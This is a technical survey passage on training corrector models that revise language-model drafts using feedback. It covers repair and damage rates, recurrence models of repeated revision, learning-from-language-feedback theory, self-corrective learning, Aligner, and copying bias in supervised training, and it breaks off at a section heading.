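# Training Corrector Models to Revise Outputs from Feedback

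## What a trained corrector is and what it means to use feedback

A corrector is a language model, or a trained mode of one, that takes a finished output, called the draft, and writes an improved version. Usually it also receives feedback on the draft, such as a test result, an error message or a critique (a written explanation of what is wrong or how to fix it). Researchers train correctors for code, mathematics, summaries and conversation, where a first attempt often misses only a requirement or two. This training can make a model better at acting on a critique. It can also make the model better at revising in general, with or without a critique, and these two effects are easy to confuse.

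*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) gives an example. The task is to summarize the setting of a story about a quiet king who never gives orders. The story ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The draft places the story in a medieval kingdom, then describes the king and the narrator. The critique is that the answer should mention the video game setting. The revision places the kingdom in the video game Minecraft and otherwise keeps the draft nearly word for word.

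A different revision might cut the sentences about the king's character and the narrator's childhood because neither is part of the setting. It would answer the question more tightly, and a grader might well prefer it to the draft. But it would still leave out the video game, and the corrector could have written it without any critique. A grader who scores only overall quality could credit the feedback for both revisions.

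### Generator, critic and corrector

Three roles recur in this literature. The generator reads a task x and writes a draft y₀. The critic reads the task and the draft and writes feedback f. The corrector then produces a revision y₁ by sampling from

p(y₁ | x, y₀, f),

the probability of each possible revision given the task, the draft and the feedback. The notation follows, with small changes, that of Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey, compare the generator to a patient, the critic to a doctor and the corrector to the treatment. One model can fill all three roles, as in the work of Saunders and colleagues, who trained single models to answer, criticize and revise. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models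 with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, used two models, with a separate critic and an "actor" that both drafts and revises.

When the feedback f is empty, the corrector reduces to p(y₁ | x, y₀), and any improvement has to come from the task, the draft and what the corrector learned in training. Saunders and colleagues call this direct refinement, and they call revision based on a critique conditional refinement. A corrector can also ignore feedback it is given. If p(y₁ | x, y₀, f) equals p(y₁ | x, y₀) for every f, the feedback has no influence, however good the revisions are.

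A corrector therefore uses a critique faithfully when its revision not only improves the output but also makes the requested change, leaves the rest alone, and would differ if the critique differed. If the critique of the Minecraft summary had instead asked for the king's name, a faithful corrector would have written "Steve" and left the video game out. Checking this last condition requires running the corrector again with different feedback, because one transcript shows only its response to one critique.

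A model can revise its answer without doing what the feedback asked. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang et al., 2026), a study of how models use feedback over several attempts, describes a task in which GPT-5.2 plays an advisor on side jobs and is told to decline off-topic questions. A user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The model answers, and the feedback is that it should have declined. Each revision still argues the point and only changes the side job it recommends (live event painting, then pet portraits, then commissions). Across 842 revisions from four benchmarks, 22% satisfied none of the outstanding requests, 34% satisfied some at least in part, and 44% satisfied all of them. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the labelling, with a prompt that the researchers developed from 14 hand-picked failures. Many revisions that satisfied every request still failed because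 they broke a requirement that the draft had met.

### Where feedback comes from

Feedback on a draft can come from the model that wrote it, from another model, perhaps a larger one or one trained to give feedback, or from people who write what they think is wrong. It can also come from tools: compilers return errors, test suites return failed cases, and search engines return documents. Everything except the model's own comments counts as outside feedback, and revision without outside feedback is self-revision. Feedback can be a pass or fail, a numerical score, or a paragraph of prose.

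In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks when the feedback came from prompting the same model. Revision worked well when reliable outside feedback was available. They identified producing the feedback as the bottleneck, which suggests examining what information the critic has that the corrector lacks.

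Yen and colleagues tested this on tasks that require specialist knowledge, where a grader checks each answer against a list of requirements called a rubric. They measured what share of the requirements missed by the first attempt were met by the best later attempt. The share was 36.5% for fresh attempts without feedback, 34.4% when the model was told only that its attempt had failed, 36.8% with critiques from a critic that had not seen the rubric, and 73.8% when the critic could read the rubric. Critiques therefore helped much here only when they contained information from the rubric. A critic in ordinary use may not have such information, because it describes what the grader checks for.

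### How correctors learn

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The trainer collects examples that each contain a task, a draft, perhaps some feedback, and a good revision, then adjusts the model's parameters so that the good revision becomes more probable given the rest. Someone or something has to supply the good revisions. (In self-corrective learning, the method of Welleck and colleagues, they come from the generator's and corrector's own better outputs.)

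Reinforcement learning doesn't need example revisions for the corrector to copy. The corrector writes revisions, a verifier (a program or model that judges whether an output is correct) or some other scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward revisions more likely. Rejection sampling is a cruder method that samples many outputs and keeps only those that pass a check. These can serve as final outputs or as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

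None of these methods requires the corrector to use f. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and the corrector can solve the problem from x alone, it can earn full reward while ignoring every critique. Xi and colleagues faced a version of this problem when building a set of critiques for mathematics. They had the actor revise ten times from each critique and kept the critique only if more than 30% of the revisions were correct. Keeping every critique that led to at least one correct revision would have let in more bad critiques that the actor had ignored while fixing the answer from its own knowledge. The stricter threshold lowers that risk but can't remove it, since a model that knows the answer may get all ten revisions right even when the critique is bad.

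### Repair and damage

Where outputs are simply right or wrong, two numbers describe a round of revision. The repair rate r is the share of wrong drafts that revision makes right. The damage rate h is the share of right drafts that revision makes wrong. (*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) calls such changes recovery and regression.) If A is the accuracy of the drafts, accuracy after revision is

A′ = A(1 − h) + (1 − A)r.

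The first term counts right drafts that stay right, and the second counts wrong drafts that become right. Revision raises accuracy only when (1 − A)r is greater than Ah.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, state the same identity in terms of 1 − h, which they call the confidence level, and r, which they call the critique score. They measured both on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama3-8B, a small open model, started at 71.0% accuracy, with a damage rate of 8.3% and a repair rate of 44.9%. The identity gives 0.710 × 0.917 + 0.290 × 0.449, or 78.1%, which matches the accuracy they observed. GPT-4 Turbo had a damage rate of only 3.2%, yet its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. It had so few wrong answers to repair that, at its repair rate of 23.9%, any damage rate above about 1.6% would lower its accuracy. A corrector that improves weak drafts can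 therefore make strong ones worse, and some systems add a separate decision about whether to revise at all.

Yang and colleagues gave the models no feedback in these experiments, so f was empty. They prompted self-correction by asking the question again, and Llama3-8B still repaired nearly half of its errors. A high repair rate after a critique is therefore weak evidence that the critique caused the repairs.

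### What the critique adds

To separate the effect of feedback from the effect of trying again, a retry control gives the model another attempt but no critique. The feedback-specific gain is the improvement with feedback minus the improvement in the retry control.

Take an invented example with 100 problems. The model gets 40 right at first, 52 after a plain retry and 60 after a critique. Compared with the drafts, the critique run looks 20 points better. Twelve of those points come from having another go, and 8 belong to the critique. The repair and damage rates show where the 8 come from. Because both runs start from the same accuracy A, the gain equals

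(1 − A)(r with critique − r on retry) + A(h on retry − h with critique).

If the retry repairs 15 of the 60 wrong drafts and spoils 3 of the 40 right ones, while the critique run repairs 22 and spoils 2, then 7 points of the critique run's 8-point lead come from additional repairs and 1 comes from spoiling one fewer right draft.

A retry can be a fresh attempt from the task alone, as in the rubric experiment, or a second pass over the draft with the critique removed. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) uses a second pass and defines "critique gain" as the result with a critic minus the result of a matched pipeline without one. A second pass is the closer comparison for a corrector because only the feedback f changes between the runs.

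Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, ran this comparison on answers in which a model had planted a fault, such as a reversed condition or the wrong software library. Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, fixed the planted fault in 95.6% of cases with simulated user feedback and in 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 77.9% of cases with feedback and in 42.7% without it. Feedback therefore added about 9 points for Gemini and 35 for Qwen, mostly because Gemini could find the fault unaided. A small gain may mean that a model does not use critiques or that it seldom needs them. Only tests on problems that the model cannot fix alone can distinguish these explanations.

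The method of scoring revisions also matters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out the cases in which the large model removed the fault with feedback but not without it. They asked a strong model which of the two revisions was better, and it chose the repaired one only 54.6% of the time. A study that relied on such preferences could easily miss a real gain.

Even a sound feedback-specific gain doesn't show that the corrector used the feedback faithfully, because part of the gain may come from learning that the draft is wrong. In coding tests by Yen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher over five tries when told only that an attempt had failed than when it made independent attempts. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) separates more of these effects by comparing four conditions: no critique, one generic critique for every draft,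 real critiques shuffled so that each draft gets another's, and critiques matched to their drafts. Shuffling preserves the style of the feedback but breaks its connection to the draft, so any advantage for matched critiques must come from their content.

Conversely, a corrector that faithfully follows a mistaken critique will make a correct draft worse, which lowers the corrector's accuracy.

### Earlier correctors and the main kinds of study

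The idea predates large language models. In machine translation, automatic post-editing systems learned from pairs of raw machine output and a translator's corrected version. Program repair tools searched for edits that would make a failing test pass, and neural versions learned from compiler errors. Language models made it practical to give feedback in ordinary prose. *Learning to Repair* (2021) trained a corrector on 843 examples in which crowdworkers gave feedback on machine-written scripts and supplied the edits that fixed them. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) describes a "reply corrector" that reads a chatbot's bad reply and the human's next message, then writes the reply the chatbot should have given. The OpenAI summarization study is also from 2022, as is a study by Welleck and colleagues that already shows the problem of attributing improvement to feedback. Their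 drafts were right on 49.0% of arithmetic problems. A corrector without feedback reached 74.3%, and one with written feedback reached 81.8%. Less than a quarter of the total improvement depended on feedback, and the model that wrote the feedback had seen the correct solution.

Later work differs in how the corrector learns and what the experimenters vary. Supervised training on pairs can show that a model learns to improve drafts, but it does not show the role of f unless the experimenters also run the corrector without f. Training a critic and a corrector together makes it harder to tell why outputs improved, since the critiques may have become better, or the corrector may have become better at using them or at the task itself. Feedback in code repair is unusually trustworthy because a failed test is a fact about the draft, but an error message rarely specifies a particular change, so it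 is hard to say what would count as following it.

Reinforcement learning on a model's revisions of its own answers leaves the feedback f empty, so it can't show that the model uses a critique, though it does measure how much revision can achieve without one. Reinforcement learning with an outside teacher comes much closer to testing this, but a privileged teacher, one that sees the reference answer or hidden tests, may give the solution away. The quality of the drafts also matters in any of these designs. Kamoi and colleagues point out that if the corrector's feedback draws on a search engine and the generator had no access to one, the improvement may only show that searching helps.

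Researchers can directly test whether a corrector depends on the feedback f by withholding or swapping it, however the corrector was trained. Critiques written by people also test transfer, because a corrector trained on orderly machine-written critiques must then handle remarks that are vague, partial or wrong.

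## Mathematical models of repeated revision

Applying the one-round identity again and again gives a simple model of repeated revision. Suppose that the repair rate r and the damage rate h stay the same in every round. If Aₜ is the accuracy after t rounds and A₀ is the accuracy of the drafts, then

Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ(1 − h) + (1 − Aₜ)r = r + (1 − r − h)Aₜ.

Accuracy stops changing when a round repairs as many answers as it spoils, that is, when (1 − A)r = Ah. Solving for A gives the limit

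A∞ = r/(r + h).

Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − r − h, so

Aₜ = A∞ + (1 − r − h)ᵗ(A₀ − A∞).

If each round repairs a wrong answer with probability r = 0.3 and spoils a right one with probability h = 0.1, accuracy that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round and 69.6% after two, and approaches 75%. The gap to that limit shrinks from 15 percentage points to 9 and then 5.4. Individual answers keep changing even at the limit, where each round repairs an average of 7.5 answers out of 100 and spoils another 7.5.

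If accuracy starts above the limit, revision lowers it. Starting from 0.90, the same corrector takes accuracy to 0.84, then 0.804, and down towards 0.75. The limit is also the break-even accuracy for a single round, so if the first round lowers accuracy, further rounds won't restore it (as long as r + h is below 1). The limit depends only on the ratio of r to h, so doubling both rates, to r = 0.6 and h = 0.2, leaves it at 0.75 but makes accuracy approach it faster.

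### Fitting the model to real revisions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this recurrence from the confidence level (1 − h) and critique score (r) they had defined a year earlier. They estimated A₀ and both rates from one round of self-revision, used the formula to predict the next rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. They used eight models and eight benchmarks but tested only some of the 64 combinations.

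The predicted curves lie close to the observed ones, but the researchers show this only in plots, without error figures. The test is also easier than it looks, because agreement in the first round follows from the identity and there may be little change left to predict after that. For example, the rates that Yang and colleagues measured in 2024 for Llama3-8B on GSM8k imply an accuracy limit of 84.4%, and the first round took the model more than halfway there. The implied limit for GPT-4 Turbo is 88.2%, below its starting accuracy, which is why revision made it less accurate.

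Changing the prompt affects both rates, often improving one while worsening the other. In the 2024 study, a prompt that urged Llama3-8B to look for errors raised its repair rate on GSM8k by 3 points, to 47.9%, and its damage rate by 14 points, to 22.3%. The implied limit drops to 68.2%, below the model's initial accuracy. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered the damage rate to 6.5% and the repair rate to 32.9%, for a limit of 83.5%, slightly worse than simply asking the question again. In the 2025 paper, the prompt "Are you sure?" similarly caused Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8k to fall round by round towards a lower limit.

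### Where constant rates fail

If a perfect verifier stops revision as soon as an answer is right, h is 0 and the formula predicts that accuracy approaches 100%. This holds only if every wrong draft has some chance of being repaired. Suppose that 40 of 100 drafts are wrong, and that the corrector repairs 20 of them with probability 0.6 per round but can never repair the other 20. The average repair rate in the first round is 0.3, and accuracy rises to 72%, as the constant-rate model predicts. But 20 of the 28 remaining errors can't be repaired, so the repair rate in the second round falls to 17%. Accuracy then reaches 76.8%, compared with the model's prediction of 80.4%, and can never exceed 80%.

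In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026), GPT-4o wrote configuration programs that set up servers and networks, and could revise each program up to three times after error messages. About 83% of tasks passed within two attempts, roughly 1% finished on the third, and 16% used all four. Further revision did not fix most of the programs that had failed twice. The same holds for fresh attempts, according to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). The chance of failing any single problem falls exponentially with the number of tries, but the benchmark as a whole can improve only as a power law if enough problems have success rates near zero.

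Gains can shrink with each revision even when the repair and damage rates are constant, so shrinking gains alone don't show that the repair rate is falling. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that seven models gained most from their first repair on a set of coding problems and almost nothing from the third and fourth, which could happen with either constant rates or a falling repair rate. In *RefineBench* (2025), which grades answers against checklists, Llama-3.1-70B's pass rate with guidance between attempts went from 4.7% to 43.2%, 59.2%, 66.9% and 69.7%. If revision never spoiled a passing answer, the repair rate fell from 40% in the first revision to 8% in the fourth. But a constant repair rate of 41% and a constant damage rate of 17% would produce nearly the same pass rates, to within about a percentage point.

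Yang and colleagues report that both rates stayed nearly constant over the rounds for Llama3-8B. This may be partly because a model that turns correct answers to easy questions into wrong ones keeps adding wrong answers that it can fix later. Yang and colleagues also set the starting accuracy artificially at six levels from 0% to 100%, and the model ended at the same accuracy each time. This is good evidence that accuracy approaches a limit, but weaker evidence that all questions share one pair of rates. If each question had its own constant rates, it would have its own limit, and the average of those limits wouldn't depend on the starting accuracy either.

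Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, tested whether rates measured at separate steps can be combined to predict final accuracy. Mistral, a small open model, solved problems again after reading another model's solution, and then a third model checked the answer and replaced it if it seemed wrong. Reitich estimated the rates for each step on two samples of problems and predicted final accuracy on a third. Rates pooled over all problems overestimated accuracy by 10.7 percentage points on the most deeply nested arithmetic and by 12.1 on pairs of linear equations. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced these errors to 6.2 and 1.7 points. Whether the last answer was right is therefore a useful summary of the state of a revision, but it leaves out the difficulty of the problem.

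The mathematical model also leaves out the effect of other text in the context. Yang and colleagues showed the language model only its latest answer at each round. *Contextual Drag* (2026) is named for the effect in which a wrong draft in the context can pull later attempts towards the same error. In that paper, GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, lost accuracy over successive refinements, while majority voting among independent solutions steadily improved accuracy.

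### Learning from what the feedback says

The recurrence has no term for the content of a critique. In the infrastructure study, an error message could identify a nonexistent argument that Qwen 7B had used, but the message didn't include the correct name, which the model often failed to find. A theory of feedback has to distinguish information that identifies an error from information that supplies the correction.

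*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of repeated revision. At each step, a learner picks one of a finite set of actions, which for a corrector would be possible drafts, and receives feedback in words. Each action also has a reward between 0 and 1 that the learner never sees. A hidden text, called the true hypothesis, determines both the rewards and the feedback. In a film recommendation task, it might describe the viewer's tastes. The learner's regret is the best available reward minus the expected reward of its choice, summed over all steps.

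Learning is possible under three conditions:

- The true hypothesis is among the learner's candidates, and the learner can work out what reward each candidate assigns to each action.
- The learner can check a candidate η against feedback o on action a. The theory represents this check as a loss ℓ(a, o, η), which is 0 when they are consistent and positive when they conflict.
- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that no other hypothesis fits it better, on average, than the one that produced it. Individual remarks can be noisy, but a critic that misleads systematically breaks this condition.

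A problem's difficulty depends on how long the learner can keep encountering actions whose rewards it can't predict from earlier feedback. Xu and colleagues call an action independent of earlier ones if two hypotheses η and η′ disagree about its reward by more than a tolerance ε, even though η fits the feedback that η′ would produce on all the earlier actions with a total excess loss of at most ε². The *transfer eluder dimension* is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, using a single tolerance of at least ε throughout. When this dimension is small, the learner can answer most questions about reward from a few pieces of feedback.

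Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that still fits the feedback. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward under the most optimistic hypothesis. Over T steps its regret is at most of the order of

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d,

ignoring further logarithmic factors, where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N counts the hypotheses that differ meaningfully. Since T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Xu and colleagues also prove that if the feedback always lets the learner tell apart hypotheses with different rewards, d is no larger than the corresponding measure for learning from the rewards themselves.

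One of their examples shows how much larger the advantage can be. The learner must find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, with k options for each step, and the reward is 1 only if every step is right. The last column uses k = 10 and L = 4. Its values are rough because the theory gives only orders of growth.

| Feedback on an attempt | Complexity grows as | k = 10, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | k^L | 10,000 |
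| Position of the first wrong step | kL | 40 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 4 |
| The whole correct chain | constant | 1 |

Consider a learner that must find a correct chain of steps, with up to ten options for each step. If the only feedback is a reward for the whole chain, each failed attempt rules out just that chain. If the feedback also shows where the first mistake is, the learner can settle the steps in order, trying at most ten options for each. If the feedback gives the correct step, the learner doesn't have to guess it.

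The last row, in which the teacher gives the answer away, is the easiest case. In this theory, fast learning means quickly finding what is hidden in one problem, not getting better at using critiques on the next. The second condition assumes the learner can already tell what a piece of feedback implies, which is the ability corrector training is supposed to produce. The complexity measure can also overstate difficulty. If feedback identifies the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards, d may be infinite even though HELiX solves the problem in one step.

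Xu and colleagues built a practical version in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes the hypotheses and scores the actions. It earned more reward than ordinary step-by-step prompting in Battleship and Minesweeper, but they caution that a language model may not propose suitably varied hypotheses or score them fairly. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) addresses part of this problem by testing each requirement extracted from feedback before relying on it. On a film recommendation task, this method succeeded 73% of the time within 20 evaluated outputs, while the prompting methods it was compared with succeeded at most 42% of the time. It was also more robust to errors in the extracted requirements, provided the test for detecting them was reliable.

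### What the models predict about training

Combining the two theories turns the rates into functions of the feedback, r(f) and h(f). Training can then improve a corrector by raising r, lowering h, or making r depend more on the content of f.

Accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to determine even the first two, the repair and damage rates. In a published test that Reitich reanalyzed, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after revising without feedback. It must have spoiled at least 8 right answers, but it could have repaired any number of its 9 errors, including none. Yang and colleagues measured both rates in their 2024 fine-tuning experiments, where two versions of Llama2-7B improved by similar amounts on GSM8k. The version trained only on wrong answers paired with right ones gained 9.1 points, with a repair rate of 23.2% and a damage rate of 19.5%. The version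 also trained on examples in which the first answer was already right gained 8.2 points, with rates of 18.4% and 10.1%. If those rates held over repeated revisions, the first model's accuracy would level off at 54% and the second's at 65%. On yes/no questions, training only on wrong answers taught the model to reverse nearly every answer, so it repaired 98.9% of its errors and spoiled 98.7% of its right answers.

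An experimenter who logs which answers changed can estimate r and h separately, but can't tell whether r depends on the critique. Suppose training lifts the accuracy of the corrector from the first example, with r = 0.3, h = 0.1 and drafts that are 60% right, from 0.66 to 0.72 after one round. Training could have raised r to 0.45 for every draft, lowered h to 0, or raised r to 0.45 only when the critique fits the draft, leaving it at 0.3 when there is no critique. With matched critiques, the first and third correctors have the same repair rate, damage rate and accuracy in every round. If the experimenter removes the critique, the first still reaches 0.72, but the third falls back to 0.66.

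## Supervised training on pairs of flawed and improved outputs

The most direct way to raise a corrector's repair rate is to train it on drafts paired with better versions of the same output. Such pairs are scarce because most datasets contain only correct answers. Researchers sample pairs from models, have people or stronger models edit drafts, or add errors to correct answers. The method affects which errors the corrector learns to fix and how often it changes a draft.

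### Self-corrective learning

Welleck and colleagues built their pairs from a model's own samples. Their method starts with a generator, a set of training problems and a value function v that scores each output. For arithmetic problems, the outputs are short Python programs, and v is 1 if the program prints the right answer and 0 otherwise. The method samples many programs for each problem from the generator and puts them all in a pool with their scores.

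The algorithm then forms pairs within the pool, where any output y can serve as the draft and any higher-scoring output y′ for the same problem can serve as its correction. Some corrections are much more useful for training than others. One problem in the paper asks how many hours Jennifer spends grooming her two dogs over 30 days, at 20 minutes per dog per day. The draft program multiplies the three numbers and gives the answer in minutes. A correction that keeps those lines and adds a division by 60 shows the corrector exactly what was wrong, whereas an equally correct program that reaches 20 hours by an unrelated route teaches it to start over.

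To favour the first sort, the algorithm draws a correction for the draft y with probability proportional to

exp(α[v(y′) − v(y)] + β s(y, y′)),

where s measures the similarity of the two outputs. The weight α favours corrections that gain more value, and β favours those that stay close to the draft. Suppose a draft has two possible corrections of equal value, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.4, and β is 5. The value terms cancel, and the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(5 × 0.9)/exp(5 × 0.4) = exp(2.5), so the algorithm draws the nearer correction about 12 times as often. In the arithmetic experiments the value terms always cancel, since every correction takes the score from 0 to 1.

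The corrector, which starts as a copy of the generator, then learns to write y′ when given the problem and y. After some training, it revises outputs from the pool. Its revisions are scored and added to the pool, a step Welleck and colleagues call exploration, and the pairing begins again. Exploration matters because a problem that no program in the pool has solved yields no pairs, so the corrector learns nothing from it until a revision happens to succeed.

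GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, solved 8.57% of GSM8k problems alone and 21.26% after one round of revision by a corrector. When the corrector revised only the wrong drafts, accuracy reached 24.22%. These results imply that it repaired 17% of the wrong drafts and damaged about 35% of the right ones. The damage lowered accuracy by only 3 points because so few drafts were right. On a mixture of four easier arithmetic datasets, the corrector repaired 57% of the wrong drafts and damaged 10% of the right ones.

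The same small corrector also improved drafts from GPT-3, a model roughly a hundred times its size. Trained only on GPT-Neo's drafts, it raised the accuracy of GPT-3's instruction-following version on GSM8k from 36.8% to 45.0%. Training on that version's own drafts raised accuracy to 45.9%. But in these runs the corrector revised only wrong drafts, which requires an answer key. If it had revised every draft and made correct ones wrong as often as it did for GPT-Neo, it would have lost nearly 13 points, more than the 8 it gained by fixing wrong drafts.

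Welleck and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. On the mixed arithmetic problems, the full method reached 78.24% accuracy when it revised only wrong drafts. Drawing pairs uniformly, regardless of closeness, gave 77.25%, so the sampling formula contributed little to accuracy, though it may have kept the edits small. Removing exploration lowered accuracy more, to 73.49% here and from 23.96% to 17.60% on GSM8k. Dropping the rule that a correction must score higher than its draft caused the largest loss, leaving accuracy at 62.35%. That is still 13 points above the drafts, but a plain retry might also have achieved part of this gain.

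Any function that scores outputs can serve as the value function. To reduce toxic language, Welleck and colleagues used a toxicity classifier, with GPT-2 as both generator and corrector. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic fell from 52.0% to 2.6%. In one example, the draft has a politician call an administration a bunch of idiots, and the revision has her dismiss its support for a trade agreement. The revision is better by the classifier's standard, but it changes more than it needed to. A corrector trained on a score learns to preserve only what the score and the similarity term reward.

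### What the feedback test measured

In Welleck and colleagues' comparison of correctors with and without written feedback, GPT-3 generated the feedback for arithmetic from the problem, the current program and a correct solution. The feedback addressed one part of the program, for instance by stating that 3 should be subtracted. If the program was right, the feedback was "Correct." Both correctors had five rounds of revision on the mixed arithmetic problems.

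| Corrector | Revises every output | Revises only wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 74.31% | 79.80% |
| With feedback | 81.76% | 82.35% |
| Difference | 7.45 points | 2.55 points |

The second column suggests that most of the advantage from feedback in the first column came from leaving correct programs alone, rather than from learning to use advice. Without feedback, the corrector lost 5.5 points by revising programs that were already correct. With feedback, it lost only 0.6, presumably because the word "Correct" signalled that no revision was needed. Once both versions leave correct programs alone, about two thirds of the advantage disappears, and a simple right-or-wrong signal could have supplied that part.

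The remaining difference is 2.55 points. The percentages fit a test set of 510 problems, so this amounts to 13 problems. Some of the difference may also come from the feedback model leaking solutions at test time, a risk that Welleck and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the arithmetic result only as a check that such feedback is feasible.

Their other feedback experiments avoid this problem. In one, the task is to write a sentence containing a given set of words. During training, the feedback lists the words that are in the chosen correction but not in the draft, as in "adding constraint word: read", so the edit always matches the feedback. This comes close to directly training the corrector to do what the feedback asks. At test time the feedback lists every missing word, and the share of required words that appear in the sentence rises from 94.58% to 95.88%. The list is computed from the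 task and the draft, so it reveals nothing the corrector couldn't have worked out alone, and the corrector already included most of the required words without feedback.

### Aligner

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) used no feedback. They wanted a small corrector that could make any chatbot's answers more helpful and less harmful, even if the chatbot's parameters were inaccessible. They trained it on about 50,000 triples of a question, an answer and a corrected answer. Open models such as Alpaca-7B and Vicuna wrote the original answers. GPT-4 corrected about 43% of them, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. Answers that already met the written principles stayed unchanged.

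The prompt for GPT-4 refers to a critique that explains how the answer breaks the rules, and asks for as few changes as possible. The corrector gets only the question and the answer, so it must learn to make the change the critique called for without reading it. Later work on critique-guided distillation gives the model the critique as well.

Aligner first learns to copy the original answer word for word, as a warm-up, and then trains on the triples that include the corrections. Ji and colleagues compare this to residual networks in image recognition, in which each layer learns what to add to its input instead of a whole new output. The warm-up improved results on two safety datasets, though they could not determine how much warm-up was best.

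The resulting corrector copies much of the original answer. For example, when a user demands a social security number to steal someone's identity, Llama2-70B-Chat refuses, and Aligner repeats the refusal almost verbatim, then adds advice on protecting one's own information. Ji and colleagues also found a direction in the corrector's internal activations that controls how much it rewrites. Adding or subtracting this direction moves the output smoothly between a near copy and a heavy revision.

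Ji and colleagues report results as net win rates, the share of comparisons that the revised answer wins minus the share it loses, with GPT-4 and human annotators as judges. Across 11 chatbots, the 7-billion-parameter version of Aligner averaged 21.9% for helpfulness and 23.8% for harmlessness on two sets of safety questions. If there were no ties, 21.9% would mean winning 61 comparisons in 100 and losing 39. The 68.9% helpfulness figure in the abstract is the average for two other tasks, responding with empathy and summarizing dialogues.

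Length might explain some of these gains, since Claude 2's answers more than tripled in average length after revision and judges often prefer longer answers. But it can't explain all of them, because the Llama2 chat models' answers became about a quarter shorter and still won most of the empathy comparisons. The gains were also uneven. After revision, Llama2-70B-Chat's answers to one set of harmful questions became slightly less harmful but also slightly less helpful.

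In a small experiment, Ji and colleagues instructed the trained corrector to prioritize empathy, helpfulness or harmlessness. On GPT-4's drafts, the instructed corrector had a net win rate over the uninstructed one of 17.7% for empathy and 21.7% for helpfulness, but only 0.2% for harmlessness. So the model retained some ability to follow instructions after training without feedback. But the instructions were the same for every draft and didn't identify what was wrong with any particular one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the corrector would act on a critique.

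A follow-up, *Stream Aligner* (2025), applies the same idea one sentence at a time. The corrector copies a good sentence and rewrites a bad one, which limits how far an early mistake can spread through the answer.

### Copying as a result of the loss

Most of the words in a good correction are already in the draft, which creates a problem for supervised training. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p over the tokens of the correction, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A model that has learned to copy the draft will give most of these tokens a very high probability, which lowers the loss.

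A corrector can achieve a low training loss without ever changing a draft. Suppose a correction has 100 tokens, of which 95 match the draft and 5 are changed, and a corrector can predict the right substitute for any wrong token but cannot detect which tokens are wrong. It minimizes its loss by giving the draft's token a probability of 95% and the substitute 5% at every position, for an average loss of 0.20. A model that ignored the draft and gave each right token a probability of 50% would have a much higher loss, 0.69. But if the first corrector writes the most probable token at each position, it returns the draft unchanged every time, so its repair rate and damage rate are both zero.

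Real correctors do better than this because they can often locate the errors in a draft. The tokens in the example are also more independent than they are in practice. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding words, so once an edit has begun, the rest of it is easier to predict. Whether the model departs from the draft may therefore depend on a single token in a long sequence, and the loss gives that token no special weight.

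Models can also copy their drafts without having been trained to revise. According to *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), small models that were prompted to revise their code often returned a nearly identical program. Supervised training doesn't always remove this tendency. For example, an editor trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset left drafts unchanged.

One remedy changes the loss. *HyperEdit* (2025) aligns the original text with the target, marks the inserted or replaced tokens, and adds a second loss averaged over those tokens alone. If the ordinary loss is an average over all 100 tokens in the example above, adding the second loss at equal weight makes each changed token count 21 times as much as an unchanged one. *NLE* (2026), which edits speech transcripts, instead adds a loss that rewards reproducing the input, because a language model adapted to editing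 may otherwise rewrite words that were fine. According to the paper, this term must stay small or it will suppress needed edits.

Another remedy is to have the corrector write only the changes. In *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026), the model writes a list of edits, and a separate program applies them to the source. The model doesn't have to reproduce unchanged text, so the main difficulty becomes locating the edits. The researchers added a loss on edit positions and found that too much weight on it harmed the model's general language ability, while too little made it worse at locating edits. *RefineX* (2025) uses similar edit programs to clean web text for training other models. Its correctors, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, performed similarly, which suggests that deciding what to remove from a web page doesn't take a large model. This may not hold for mathematics,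 where the corrector has to supply something new. A model that writes edits can also still avoid correcting the text by writing none.

### Whether to train on unchanged drafts

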